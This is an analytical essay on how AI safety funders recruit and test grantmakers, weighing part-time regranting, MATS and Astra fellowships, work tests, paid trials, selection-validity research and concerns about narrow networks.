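In May 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the idea that these differences matter much by asking Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers when temporary recommenders could direct millions of dollars. He argued that if the Survival and Flourishing Fund's approach works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why they weren't fully funded if grantmakers were the only thing missing.

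Muehlhauser answered the next day, without discussing the five individually, that a good organisation can still be short of money for several reasons:

- It wants money from other funders as well, so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving.
- It could use more money to do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more money, and Coefficient Giving can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
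- It is in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody has time to look at it.

Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

The first two reasons answer Alexander's either-or well. Short-term recommenders can do useful work while a larger funder with a different bar declines the same grants, so the funding gaps aren't evidence that anyone is incompetent. But the other two reasons partly support his point. If good organisations are waiting because nobody has time to assess them, Coefficient Giving needs more people for ordinary evaluation, which recommenders practise all the time.

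Muehlhauser also said that his new staff would mainly do strategy and founder search, while recommenders mostly respond to applications. This shows what his team wanted to hire for, but not that recommenders would be bad at strategy or founder search, since they have had little chance to try either. His early-career hires had contributed to strategy within 18 months, so a new hire can evidently learn it on the job.

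He gave no examples of the recommenders' grants that he doubted, so readers can't check whether his private information justified his doubts. One reader suggested that he tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of his reasons applied to which applicants, but there was no reply in the thread. Doing so would be the second step of Zhang's procedure on a larger scale.

Quick judgement may also be getting more useful in staff jobs. A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders already expected less rigour than they had a year earlier. A recommender used to deciding on limited evidence would adjust to that faster than someone used to spending months on one question.

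The case for active grantmaking has not been publicly proven. Muehlhauser reports strong success and says much of it came from finding founders outside the team's network, but he gives no figures. Aaron Scher, another commenter, said he would want much more evidence before taking such a job, because in his experience building up a field is very hard. Buhl, who had done some work helping new projects start, thought that founding one project yourself was usually better than getting other people to found a couple, because it's hard to pass on a vision and to find talented people who aren't already busy. If the sceptics are right, funders may shift back towards evaluating applications, and part-time experience would become better preparation for the staff job.

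### Whether judgement lasts without direct work

Another problem is that a part-time grantmaker's judgement may depend on keeping their other job. Caleb Parikh, who used to make grants full-time, doubts that full-time grantmaking develops deep views.

On this view, a funder that hires a good part-time grantmaker takes them away from the work that made them good. Researchers find out which methods are failing by trying them, often well before anyone publishes the result. Grantmakers learn about research largely from applicants, who have a reason to sound optimistic. Becker noticed only a small change in how people treated him when he had $50,000 to give away, but Hazell says the money does change how people behave towards a staff grantmaker. He also says the job covers too many topics for anyone to know most of them in depth, so grantmakers have to defer to other people a fair amount.

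Muehlhauser would presumably reply that staff learn things researchers don't. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and its staff can see how the projects turned out and have access to private information about grantees. An interpretability researcher may know more than they do about interpretability but much less about why new organisations fail.

Nobody seems to have compared the same person's grants before and after a move, so we can only guess how fast their judgement fades. The rate probably depends on the skill. Someone who has learned to ask other funders for their reasons, or to admit what they don't know in a writeup, can keep doing so for decades. Knowledge of a fast-moving research area could be badly out of date in two years. A former researcher's technical opinions may therefore be most valuable soon after the move, when the researcher has the least experience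 of the rest of the job.

Funders could partly solve this by using part-time experts alongside their staff. David T, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, described part-time external reviewers as the standard way for funders to widen their expertise. He gave the example of space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages and need specialist knowledge. He acknowledged that AI specialists who work in the field and are independent might be harder to find. But a staff grantmaker who used to do research would at least know whom to ask.

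## Fellowships, work tests and paid trials

A funder can also try out a grantmaker by taking them on as a fellow, setting them a work test or employing them for a few months on trial. The funder chooses the tasks, so it can include the strategy work and searches for founders that part-time grantmakers rarely get to do, and it can check the work before paying out any grants. But fellowships and paid trials are usually full-time, and many of the researchers and founders who make grants part-time probably wouldn't pause their main jobs for one.

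The table compares these methods with part-time grant authority and with reviewing projects on grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety funding opportunities. The supervision and likeness entries are rough judgements based on how the organisers describe each route.

| Route | Supervision | Likeness to the staff job | Cost to the candidate | Time until the employer learns something | What outsiders can see |
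|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time grant authority | Usually light | Real money, mostly for other people's proposals | A few hours a week | Months or years | Written reasons, at some funders |
| MATS stream | Close, by staff mentors | Very close | Probably 12 weeks full-time, with a stipend | Weeks | Very little |
| Astra fellowship | Weekly meetings with a mentor | Depends on the mentor | Five months full-time, with a stipend | Weeks or months | Any research the fellow publishes |
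| Work test | None until somebody marks it | One small part of the job | Hours | Days | Nothing |
| Three-month paid trial | A manager | The job itself | Leaving or pausing another job | Three months | Very little |
| Reviews on grantmaking.ai | Light | Judging proposals only | As much time as the reviewer likes | Unknown | Most of it |

### Fellowships beside Coefficient Giving's staff

MATS, the research training program that Ryan Kidd runs, has a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. According to MATS, they investigate and write up grants with a mentor, process incoming proposals, and draft sections of future calls for proposals. They also do active grantmaking, which might involve interviewing outside experts about a gap in the field, writing up how important and neglected it is, and pitching the work to people who could do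 it. The mix of tasks depends partly on how technical the fellow is and how comfortable they seem with public-facing work.

This covers most of what a staff grantmaker does, and MATS promises fellows about as much freedom as a new grantmaker on the team has. Co-leading an investigation also eases the problem of trust that Julian Hazell described, because the mentor can see which questions the fellow forgot to ask and correct a bad recommendation before it becomes a grant.

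MATS doesn't give the stream's dates, pay or number of places, but its general terms are a reasonable guide. *Open Thread 448* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, advertised a 12-week MATS program from 19 January to 10 April 2027, with $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. A grantmaking stream would fit in its track on founding organisations and building the field, but it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving is taking fellows in that cohort.

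Twelve full-time weeks come to about 480 hours. A Long-Term Future Fund manager working 3 to 10 hours a week would need one to three years to work that many. Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have even less time to show how they investigate. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) says that even with extra hours he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. By contrast, a mentor at Coefficient Giving can ask a fellow to spend two weeks on one proposal.

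Supervising fellows takes time from staff who are already in short supply at Coefficient Giving. If a mentor spent five hours a week on a fellow, a 12-week fellowship would take 60 hours. That is enough to investigate about one to five grants, using Open Philanthropy's old guess of 13 to 75 hours each. Two of the stream's four mentors, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, are program officers. The other two are the team's chief of staff and a program operations associate, so the program officers don't have to do all the supervision.

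Hazell also names the Astra fellowship as a way to test one's fit for grantmaking. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts many AI safety organisations, runs it. The *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* offers $8,400 a month for full-time work from September 2026 to February 2027. A recruitment post on CEA's forum describes this as a five-month fellowship, which would make the total about $42,000. Coefficient Giving's lowest starting salary for a senior program associate would be about $63,000 over five months. The stream has more than 25 mentors, many from grantmaking organisations, but the number of fellows isn't public.

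Astra tests grantmaking less directly than the MATS stream does, because most fellows do research on their mentor's priorities. But Constellation lists Claire Zabel as a mentor, and her team at Coefficient Giving also researches AI strategy, recruits founders and works with companies, according to its 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR means global catastrophic risks). A fellow who spent five months writing strategy memos for Zabel could try out a good part of a job on her team without investigating any grants.

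Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. That figure includes every kind of job in the field. The program also selects people who already know a lot about AI risk, some of whom would have found such work anyway. Neither program seems to have published how many of its fellows became grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving is not publicly known to have hired anyone after one of these placements.

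Someone can also do part-time grantmaking before a fellowship. Constellation lists grantmaking experience as a preferred qualification, so a year at a small fund might help someone get a fellowship working with a staff grantmaker, who could then judge their work first-hand.

### Work tests and the 2026 hiring round

A work test is a short task that resembles part of the job. Every candidate gets the same one, so an employer can compare their answers directly. Employers can't do that with the records of two fund managers who handled different applications. EA Funds set work tests for its 2021 appointments, and some Astra mentors set them too.

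In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving set out to hire more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists across five teams. It told applicants that the skills it wanted were "hard to predict from resumes alone". It used a single process to assess each candidate for every team that interested them, and left the choice of team until the final stages. It said it might use AI to help with the first screening, including to detect AI-drafted applications, but that a person would make every decision.

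Coefficient Giving didn't publish the stages in between. They very likely included work tests, which the organisation has used heavily, but their number and length aren't public. It also isn't known how many people the organisation hired in this round. According to the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), it was advertising for recruiters in August 2026 and offering $5,000 for any referral that led to a hire, so it evidently still wanted more candidates.

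A written test can show some of the qualities in the advertisement, such as whether a candidate can grasp a complex issue quickly and find the best arguments on each side. A fellowship gives the employer time to see whether they will push a badly defined project forward for months and build relationships with people in government and at AI companies, which a written test can't show. These last two qualities matter more as the job shifts towards active grantmaking.

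Candidates can also now ask a language model to assess the proposal and write the memo in a take-home test, which makes it harder for the employer to tell whose judgement they are marking. A live discussion of the answer would help, since the candidate would have to defend it and respond to new facts. Watching the candidate work for a few weeks would also help.

### Paid trials

Open Philanthropy used both work tests and trials to recruit research analysts in 2018, as Luke Muehlhauser describes in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019). More than 800 people applied, and remote work tests helped narrow the pool of applicants. Open Philanthropy then offered 17 people a three-month trial and eventually hired five. These were research jobs, but the organisation was looking for general reasoning ability, which it also wants in grantmakers.

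Fewer than a third of those 17 trial offers led to a permanent job, although some people may have turned down the trial or lost interest during it. A recent graduate might accept those odds for three months' pay and a good reference more readily than someone who would have to resign from a research post.

The search for a full-time chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in autumn 2023, followed a similar plan. The fund intended to interview about 30 candidates and pay them to do trial tasks, then offer one person a three-month trial as chair. If that person did at least as well as expected, the job would become permanent. On 21 November the fund said it had assessed a first batch of applications but hadn't finished hiring. The search seems to have ended without an appointment, and there is no public account of whether anyone started the three-month trial.

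The trial looked like a good deal for the fund. At the advertised salary, three months would have cost $30,000 to $60,000. Linchuan Zhang guessed that a good chair would add between $500,000 and $5 million of value a year, or at least $125,000 a quarter. Even if the first person failed, the fund would have lost little compared with keeping the wrong chair for several years. The main danger was that a chair on trial would already be making final decisions about grants, with only the head of EA Funds above them.

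Three months would have been long enough to discover most of the problems Zhang warned candidates about, such as dreading meetings, hating to disappoint people or finding it very stressful to ask for money. At the previous year's rate, about 220 applications would have arrived in that time, so the head of EA Funds could have seen many of the chair's decisions but hardly any of their results.

The fund treated substantial grantmaking experience as desirable but not essential. It said this experience would make the appointment much less risky, but it was tentatively willing to take the risk for an otherwise excellent candidate. The paid trial therefore gave candidates without a part-time grantmaking record a chance to show some of the abilities that such a record would already have shown.

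### A public record on grantmaking.ai

In April 2026, the team behind grantmaking.ai announced that it wanted the site to be a place where new grantmakers could prove their ability. Anyone can review the projects listed there. People who consistently write thoughtful reviews would build a public track record, and the best of them might get money to regrant. The team was also considering a training cohort whose members would learn to evaluate grants while building their records.

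The first part of the plan has started. According to Manifund's *grantmaking ai*, the site opened a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with final decisions due by 28 July 2026. The organisers set aside $100,000 of this as regranting budgets for the top commenters. In July, Manifund's page for the round listed no awards, and it isn't publicly known whether any commenter has received a budget. There is no sign yet that the training cohort has begun.

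The round's official reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, had all been regrantors on Manifund before. The organisers chose people with track records to make the main decisions, so newcomers had to show their ability by commenting.

Newcomers who review projects on grantmaking.ai can argue publicly against a project that gets funded or for one that doesn't, which is a clear advantage over most part-time grantmaking. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the reasons for 331 grants by 22 regrantors, about 15 each, but leaves out the projects they rejected. An employer reading a newcomer's comments on grantmaking.ai could see judgements both for and against projects.

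The comments may be less independent than they look, because someone who reads three enthusiastic reviews before writing a fourth is likely to be influenced by them, and disagreeing with a well-known reviewer can be awkward. The team considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for the first round. Each record would be more useful to an employer if reviewers were asked to submit a private score before seeing anyone else's. Commenters also don't put any money at risk, so an employer can't tell from their reviews how they would behave once applicants depend on them.

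### How well these methods predict performance

Personnel researchers have studied work tests, trials and interviews for decades, mostly in ordinary jobs. They usually report a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between candidates' scores on a selection method and a later measure of their job performance, most often a supervisor's rating. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

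*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Paul Sackett and colleagues, 2022) argued that many of the accepted figures were too high.

Sackett and colleagues disagreed with earlier researchers about a statistical correction. Researchers can compare scores with job performance only for people who were hired. If an employer hires only high scorers, their scores will all be similar, and the correlation among them will understate how well the method would sort all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often adjusted it too far, partly because many studies tested existing employees whom the employer hadn't selected by that method.

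The table gives both sets of figures. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score the answers by a fixed scheme. The researchers call a work test a "work sample" and a trial a "job tryout".

| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Chance that an above-average scorer performs above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
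| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | No revised figure | 65% |

The last column uses the newer figure where there is one. It shows the chance as 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the validity coefficient, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would give 50%.

These are modest improvements on a coin toss, but they matter more when an employer can choose from many candidates. Suppose the Long-Term Future Fund had given its trial tasks to 30 candidates and picked the highest scorer. On average, that person would be about as good as the seventh or eighth best of the 30 if the tasks had a validity of 0.33, and about as good as the fourth best if they had a validity of 0.54.

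Combining methods also helps if they measure different things. Based on the 2022 figures, a work sample and a structured interview would have a combined validity of 0.53 if their scores were uncorrelated, which would raise the chance in the last column to 68%. If the scores had a correlation of 0.3, the combined validity would be 0.47. A part-time grantmaking record would also improve the prediction to the extent that it shows something the test and interview miss, such as how a person treats applicants after six months of rejecting proposals.

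The length of the record probably matters much less. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of years of job experience at only 0.18. If grantmaking is like other jobs in this respect, an employer should give more weight to what a candidate did at a fund than to how long they were there.

Grantmaking differs from most of the jobs in this research, though, because nobody knows for years how well a grantmaker has done. A supervisor who rates a new grantmaker after 12 months is largely rating whether their decisions seemed sensible, and the same supervisor may have marked that person's work test. The test could then predict the rating well without predicting whether the grants did any good.

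Work samples are also better suited to testing applicants who already know the job. A researcher applying for a first grantmaking job has never evaluated a grant. A former fund manager would do better on the test partly because of practice, and the researcher might catch up within weeks of starting. An employer that relied heavily on the test could therefore overrate part-time grantmaking experience.

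The figure for job tryouts comes from employers that hired people with minimal screening, watched them for roughly six to eight months, and dismissed those who fell short. Open Philanthropy's trials were half that length, and candidates had already passed several rounds of tests. Candidates who get that far are more alike, so it is harder to tell them apart in a trial.

A funder could avoid some of the delay by asking candidates to assess old proposals whose outcomes it already knows. It would have to remove the names and choose obscure cases, since anyone in the field would recognise an early METR proposal. It would also know the results only of projects that went ahead, and would have to guess how those that nobody funded would have turned out. But a candidate could assess a few dozen such proposals in a week, and the funder could then compare their forecasts with real results before offering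 them a job.

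## Whether the route narrows who becomes a program officer

Some critics say that the people who hand out AI safety money come from one small circle. Part-time grantmaking could make this worse. Established grantmakers pick new part-time grantmakers from people they know, and large funders then favour candidates who have already made grants. People outside the circle who miss out on part-time posts look less experienced when they apply for staff jobs.

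The route could narrow the field when funds appoint part-time grantmakers or when funders hire staff. Checking the first would mean comparing the people funds appoint with the people who would apply if anyone could. Checking the second would mean finding out whether funders prefer a candidate with a grantmaking record to a similar candidate without one. Neither comparison seems to be public. The available evidence suggests that funds mostly appoint people they know, but that large funders rarely hire those people afterwards.

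### How large the effect could be

A made-up example shows why the second step matters so much. Take some group of people, say those who live far from San Francisco and Washington. Suppose they make up 15% of part-time grantmakers and 25% of the staff whom funders hire through open rounds. Their share of all staff then depends on how many staff come through part-time work:

| Staff who come through part-time work | The group's share of all staff |
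|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| One in eight | 24% |
| A fifth | 23% |
| Half | 20% |
| Four-fifths | 17% |
| All | 15% |

If a fifth of staff come through part-time work, for example, the group's share is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 25%, or 23%. Roughly one in eight of the staff grantmakers counted earlier came through part-time work. At that rate, a team of 70 would have about one fewer member of the group than if it hired only through open rounds. If a funder seldom hires from its part-time grantmakers, even a badly skewed set of them can't change its staff much.

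The example counts every job equally, which may understate the effect if former part-time grantmakers hold a larger share of the senior jobs than of all jobs. Max Daniel is now a senior program officer and Michael Aird runs Longview's AI grantmaking, but three careers are too few to show whether this is generally true.

It also assumes that open rounds are fair, and they may not be. If the group made up 40% of the people who could do the job well, open rounds would already have reduced its share by 15 percentage points, and part-time grantmaking would reduce it by about one more. In that case, the open rounds would be the main concern for anyone worried about narrowness.

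### How funds find part-time grantmakers

EA Funds gave an unusually detailed account of how it chose Bergal and Daniel in 2021. It asked its managers, trustees and advisers to nominate candidates, who could then nominate others. Vollmer and Deere said they kept the process private because fund managers control large sums and see sensitive information, and a stranger's judgement and trustworthiness are considerably harder to check. They also believed that managers with large networks did substantially better.

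EA Funds had some evidence for relying on its contacts. Candidates recommended directly to EA Funds did substantially better on the anonymised work tests than those recommended by other candidates or community members. Anonymous marking makes it unlikely that the graders were just favouring their friends. But every candidate in this comparison had been recommended by someone, so it doesn't show how people without connections would have done. Candidates close to EA Funds may also have scored higher because they had a better idea of what its graders wanted to read.

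One reader of the announcement wanted to be a guest manager but didn't know who would nominate them. They guessed that they had a 5% to 10% chance of being as good as the people EA Funds was choosing, which they thought was worth an hour's work on an application, and they suggested a ten-minute form for people in the same position. EA Funds replied that it would first need a faster and more reliable way to screen applications. It added that its process would already include people as well connected as this reader, which was probably less reassuring to people with fewer connections.

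EA Funds worried that relying too much on informal references could create an echo chamber, so it tried to balance them with test results. It also hoped that guest managers would bring in different viewpoints, but it found these managers through much the same private process.

In a 2023 comment, former manager Becca Kagan said she hadn't returned to the Long-Term Future Fund because it moved money mainly within existing social circles. She also thought the fund had been recruiting managers from "too narrow of a pool". She believed a fair number of people could do the job well, especially with more time and support, though she hadn't done the hiring herself and said she could be wrong.

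Kagan also says that managers with little time relied heavily on their own networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they had heard of were much more likely to get money. The fund easily found effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community centred on LessWrong) to support, but it was less likely to notice promising people from elsewhere. New organisations with large budgets and unfamiliar plans took the longest to evaluate, so managers tended to fund individuals instead, or to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion. If she is right that lack of time made this worse, appointing a more varied set of managers wouldn't fix it unless they also had more time.

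Manifund has let people apply to become regrantors, but it also draws heavily on people it already knows. Several of its 2025 regrantors, including Tamay Besiroglu, Lisa Thiergart and Marius Hobbhahn, had earlier received money through Manifund. Its 2026 wish list, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, has 34 names. Going by the list's descriptions, 19 of them had already given away or received Manifund money, including 15 former regrantors and four people listed as successful grantees. The category for people who would connect Manifund to different fields, countries, organisations or age groups contains one person, a student on leave to work at Constellation in Berkeley. Manifund admits that it could use more people in this category.

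Manifund returns to the same people because it wants those who have made good choices before to have more money to give away. This is a sensible way to reward judgement, but nobody can build a record of good grants without a budget, so people who got a budget early have a lasting advantage over equally good people who didn't.

At Lightcone Commons, Habryka recruits evaluators himself, although donors can bring their own. He had confirmed seven by name for the first round, and at least four of them had made or recommended AI safety grants before, including Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn has also picked recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund by asking people he thinks would be good at it. Three of the six recommenders the fund named in 2024 were among the nine it named in 2025. The other six named in 2025 may have been new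 or may have served anonymously the year before.

### Whether funders then favour them

There is much less evidence that large funders prefer people who have made grants part-time. As far as public sources show, Coefficient Giving's AI and capacity building teams have hired almost nobody with that experience since 2023.

Funders that valued grantmaking experience for its own sake could also hire from conventional foundations. In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, searched LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies at five AI safety funders for people with that background. He found nobody working on AI safety grants who had previously been a grantmaker outside effective altruism. The closest matches were one person who had run fundraising at conventional charities for a decade and three with a few years' experience at mainstream nonprofits. Biographies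 leave things out, as Bergal's and Daniel's do, but the pattern suggests that funders care more about whether candidates know the field than whether they have made grants.

He suggested to Habryka that funders hire professional grantmakers from conventional foundations to examine budgets, staffing and performance targets, and have part-time advisers answer the technical questions. This would open the staff jobs to people with no connection to AI safety. However, Coefficient Giving's staff also have to decide what the field needs, and an outsider would take time to learn that.

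Publicly advertised hiring rounds don't necessarily produce a varied team either. When Luke Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired early in their careers, a commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, and thought that other graduates would want to know this before applying. Four people are a very small sample, and the universities may not have influenced the hiring decisions. For example, student groups there could have introduced the four to AI safety early.

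Open rounds can also favor candidates with a friend on the team, who might find out the same day whether they should apply. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought he was qualified to make grants for work on increasing human intelligence, which some people in AI safety consider a high priority. He messaged a couple of people to ask whether applying would be worth his time, and heard nothing back.

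Location can also narrow who gets staff jobs. The 2023 advertisement for a full-time chair of the Long-Term Future Fund strongly favored candidates in the San Francisco Bay Area, although the fund would seriously consider remote candidates and would probably sponsor visas. A commenter worried that this would help keep funding concentrated there. Parikh replied that the other full-time staff worked in Berkeley and found being in the same place very useful. He expected the Bay Area to have more of the fund's grantees than any other place of similar size, though far from a majority. He also thought the team might move if a good candidate couldn't. Linchuan Zhang added that there was more money to raise in the Bay Area, but conceded that nearly all his calls with donors had been online.

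Many of the fund's part-time managers also lived around Berkeley, but they had less need to, since someone can read applications for five hours a week from almost anywhere.

### Researchers and advocates

The director of the Center for AI Policy also counted how many grantmakers had worked in politics. He concluded that people with a background in academic-style research outnumbered political advocacy experts by almost four to one at the same five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

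To count as an expert, someone needed the equivalent of several years' full-time work in politics or government, including some experience of directly persuading people to take a political position. Writing policy papers at a Washington think tank didn't qualify. He counted doubtful cases partly on each side:

| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
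| Clear advocacy expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

Some of these choices are debatable. He counted some recent graduates as researchers because he thought university had shaped most of their experience, and his close calls included unfilled jobs at Longview. The ratio also depends heavily on the five close calls. Counting them all as advocates would lower it to about two to one, and counting them all as researchers would raise it to almost nine to one. Researchers come out well ahead either way, but "four to one" is more precise than the method allows.

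He argued that this imbalance probably explains why funders have paid for so much more research than advocacy. But he also estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate among people working on AI governance in the United States. By his figures, researchers made up 79% of the grantmakers and 75% of the field. If the grantmakers had matched the field, they would have included six advocates instead of five.

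Grantmakers who used to be researchers may have funded a field full of people like themselves, or funders may have hired mostly researchers because the field contained mostly researchers. A count from a single year can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether part-time grantmaking contributed, because it combines staff with part-time fund managers and publicly named recommenders.

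He wasn't a neutral observer, because all five funders had turned down his organisation, which had run out of money and stopped operating. His count is also out of date, since Open Philanthropy had only just hired its first clear expert in political advocacy, and Coefficient Giving recruited Caleb Watney to lead its US policy team the following year.

Still, the correspondence he published shows how a lack of political experience can affect a decision. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told his organisation that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Deferring was probably better than guessing, but a grantmaker who can't judge the work has to choose whom to believe, and is likely to ask people they already know. He claimed, based on private conversations, that many of the funders' outside advisers were quite junior, such as first-time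 congressional fellows who had recently moved to Washington.

### How part-time posts can widen access

Part-time grantmaking can also bring in people a funder would never have hired. A campaigner or civil servant can try it without leaving their job, moving to Washington or deciding to be a grantmaker for the next five years.

The donor also takes less risk. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund argues that hiring, management, training and trust can all make it hard for foundations to expand. It says it is much easier to find talented people, give them budgets and raise those budgets if their grants turn out well. Wasting $50,000 is also a much smaller mistake than putting the wrong person in charge of part of a large portfolio, so a donor can take a chance on somebody unusual.

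Manifund seems willing to do this. It doesn't think contrarian or controversial views should disqualify a regrantor. The policy and advocacy section of its 2026 wish list includes Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, who has helped pass state laws on AI safety, and Michael Trazzi, a former filmmaker who organises protests against the AI race. Their backgrounds are closer to those that the Center for AI Policy's director found missing at the large funders. If people like them became regrantors and made good grants, a large funder would have less reason to think it needed another researcher.

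Part-time posts suit some people better than others. The Long-Term Future Fund's earlier managers and Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers, and people with a good salary and no children to look after can more easily work unpaid in the evenings. EA Funds also found in 2021 that more experienced candidates typically had less time to offer. Lightcone Commons now pays its evaluators, but their pay depends on how much money donors route through them, which a new evaluator can't know in advance.

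A fund could keep most of the benefits by paying a fixed fee and setting aside a few places for people nobody had nominated. It could begin with a short public form, give the most promising applicants the same anonymous work test as everyone else, and start those who did best as guest managers with small budgets. This would take some staff time, but it would also provide a comparison between people the fund already knew and strangers, which EA Funds didn't have in 2021.

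### Background, network and opinion

Grantmakers can have similar backgrounds, know the same people or hold the same opinions. These similarities don't always occur together, and they affect grants in different ways.

A grantmaker's background affects which proposals they can judge without help. A machine learning researcher may evaluate an interpretability project very well but have little idea whether a lobbying campaign is any good. A funder can partly make up for this by asking specialists, if it knows which ones to trust.

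A grantmaker's network affects which projects they hear about and which applicants get the benefit of the doubt. EA Funds may well be right that well-connected managers do better, but a second manager with the same connections adds much less than the first. Suppose each of five regrantors hears about 40% of the promising small projects in the field. If their networks are independent, together they will hear about roughly 92% (1 minus 0.6 to the power of 5). If they all know the same people, together they will hear about only 40%.

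Sharing applications reduces the need for connections. According to *Closing the LTFF*, nearly all the Long-Term Future Fund applications cleared for sharing went into Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there can read proposals from people none of them has met, though they may still trust those people less than applicants they know.

Grantmakers' opinions matter even when they all read the same applications and understand them equally well. People who know each other don't always agree, so a donor can pick all the grantmakers personally and still end up with a wide range of views. Habryka writes that Tallinn has recruited people with quite different perspectives and given them a lot of freedom, which has led to grants for longevity research and for a campaign to give rivers legal rights, among other things. More of METR's 2025 grant came from the freedom track than from the main one, which also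 suggests that a result can depend on which group is deciding, though the tracks had different purposes.

Recruiting through a network can also narrow the range of opinion unintentionally. In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund had many more strong applicants focused on the long-term future than on present-day problems such as poverty. EA Funds approached additional candidates to improve the balance, but said it would still choose mostly by performance in its hiring process. A commenter complained that everyone running the fund seemed strongly associated with the long-term side, although the fund was supposed to serve the whole effective altruism movement.

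For small grants, networks probably make the most difference, because so many applicants are new and have little else to show. Kagan saw this happen. For a program officer at Coefficient Giving, opinions about strategy probably matter more. A decision to shift money from research to advocacy could redirect tens of millions of dollars, far more than the fund would have spent on any one applicant unknown to its managers. Networks still matter when program officers look for founders, because those people haven't applied. Background may matter least on its own. A former campaigner who knows the same people as the rest of the team and agrees with them about what the field needs might recommend much the same grants.

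A grantmaker with an unusual opinion also needs a way to act on it. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored applications from -5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average score was above a threshold. The threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for much of the fund's history and later rose to 2.9. If one manager gave a project a 5 and two others each gave it a 1, the average would be 2.3, which is enough for funding at a threshold of 2.0 but not at 2.9. A Manifund regrantor who loved the same project could fund it alone, and at Lightcone Commons no other evaluator or donor could block the grant.
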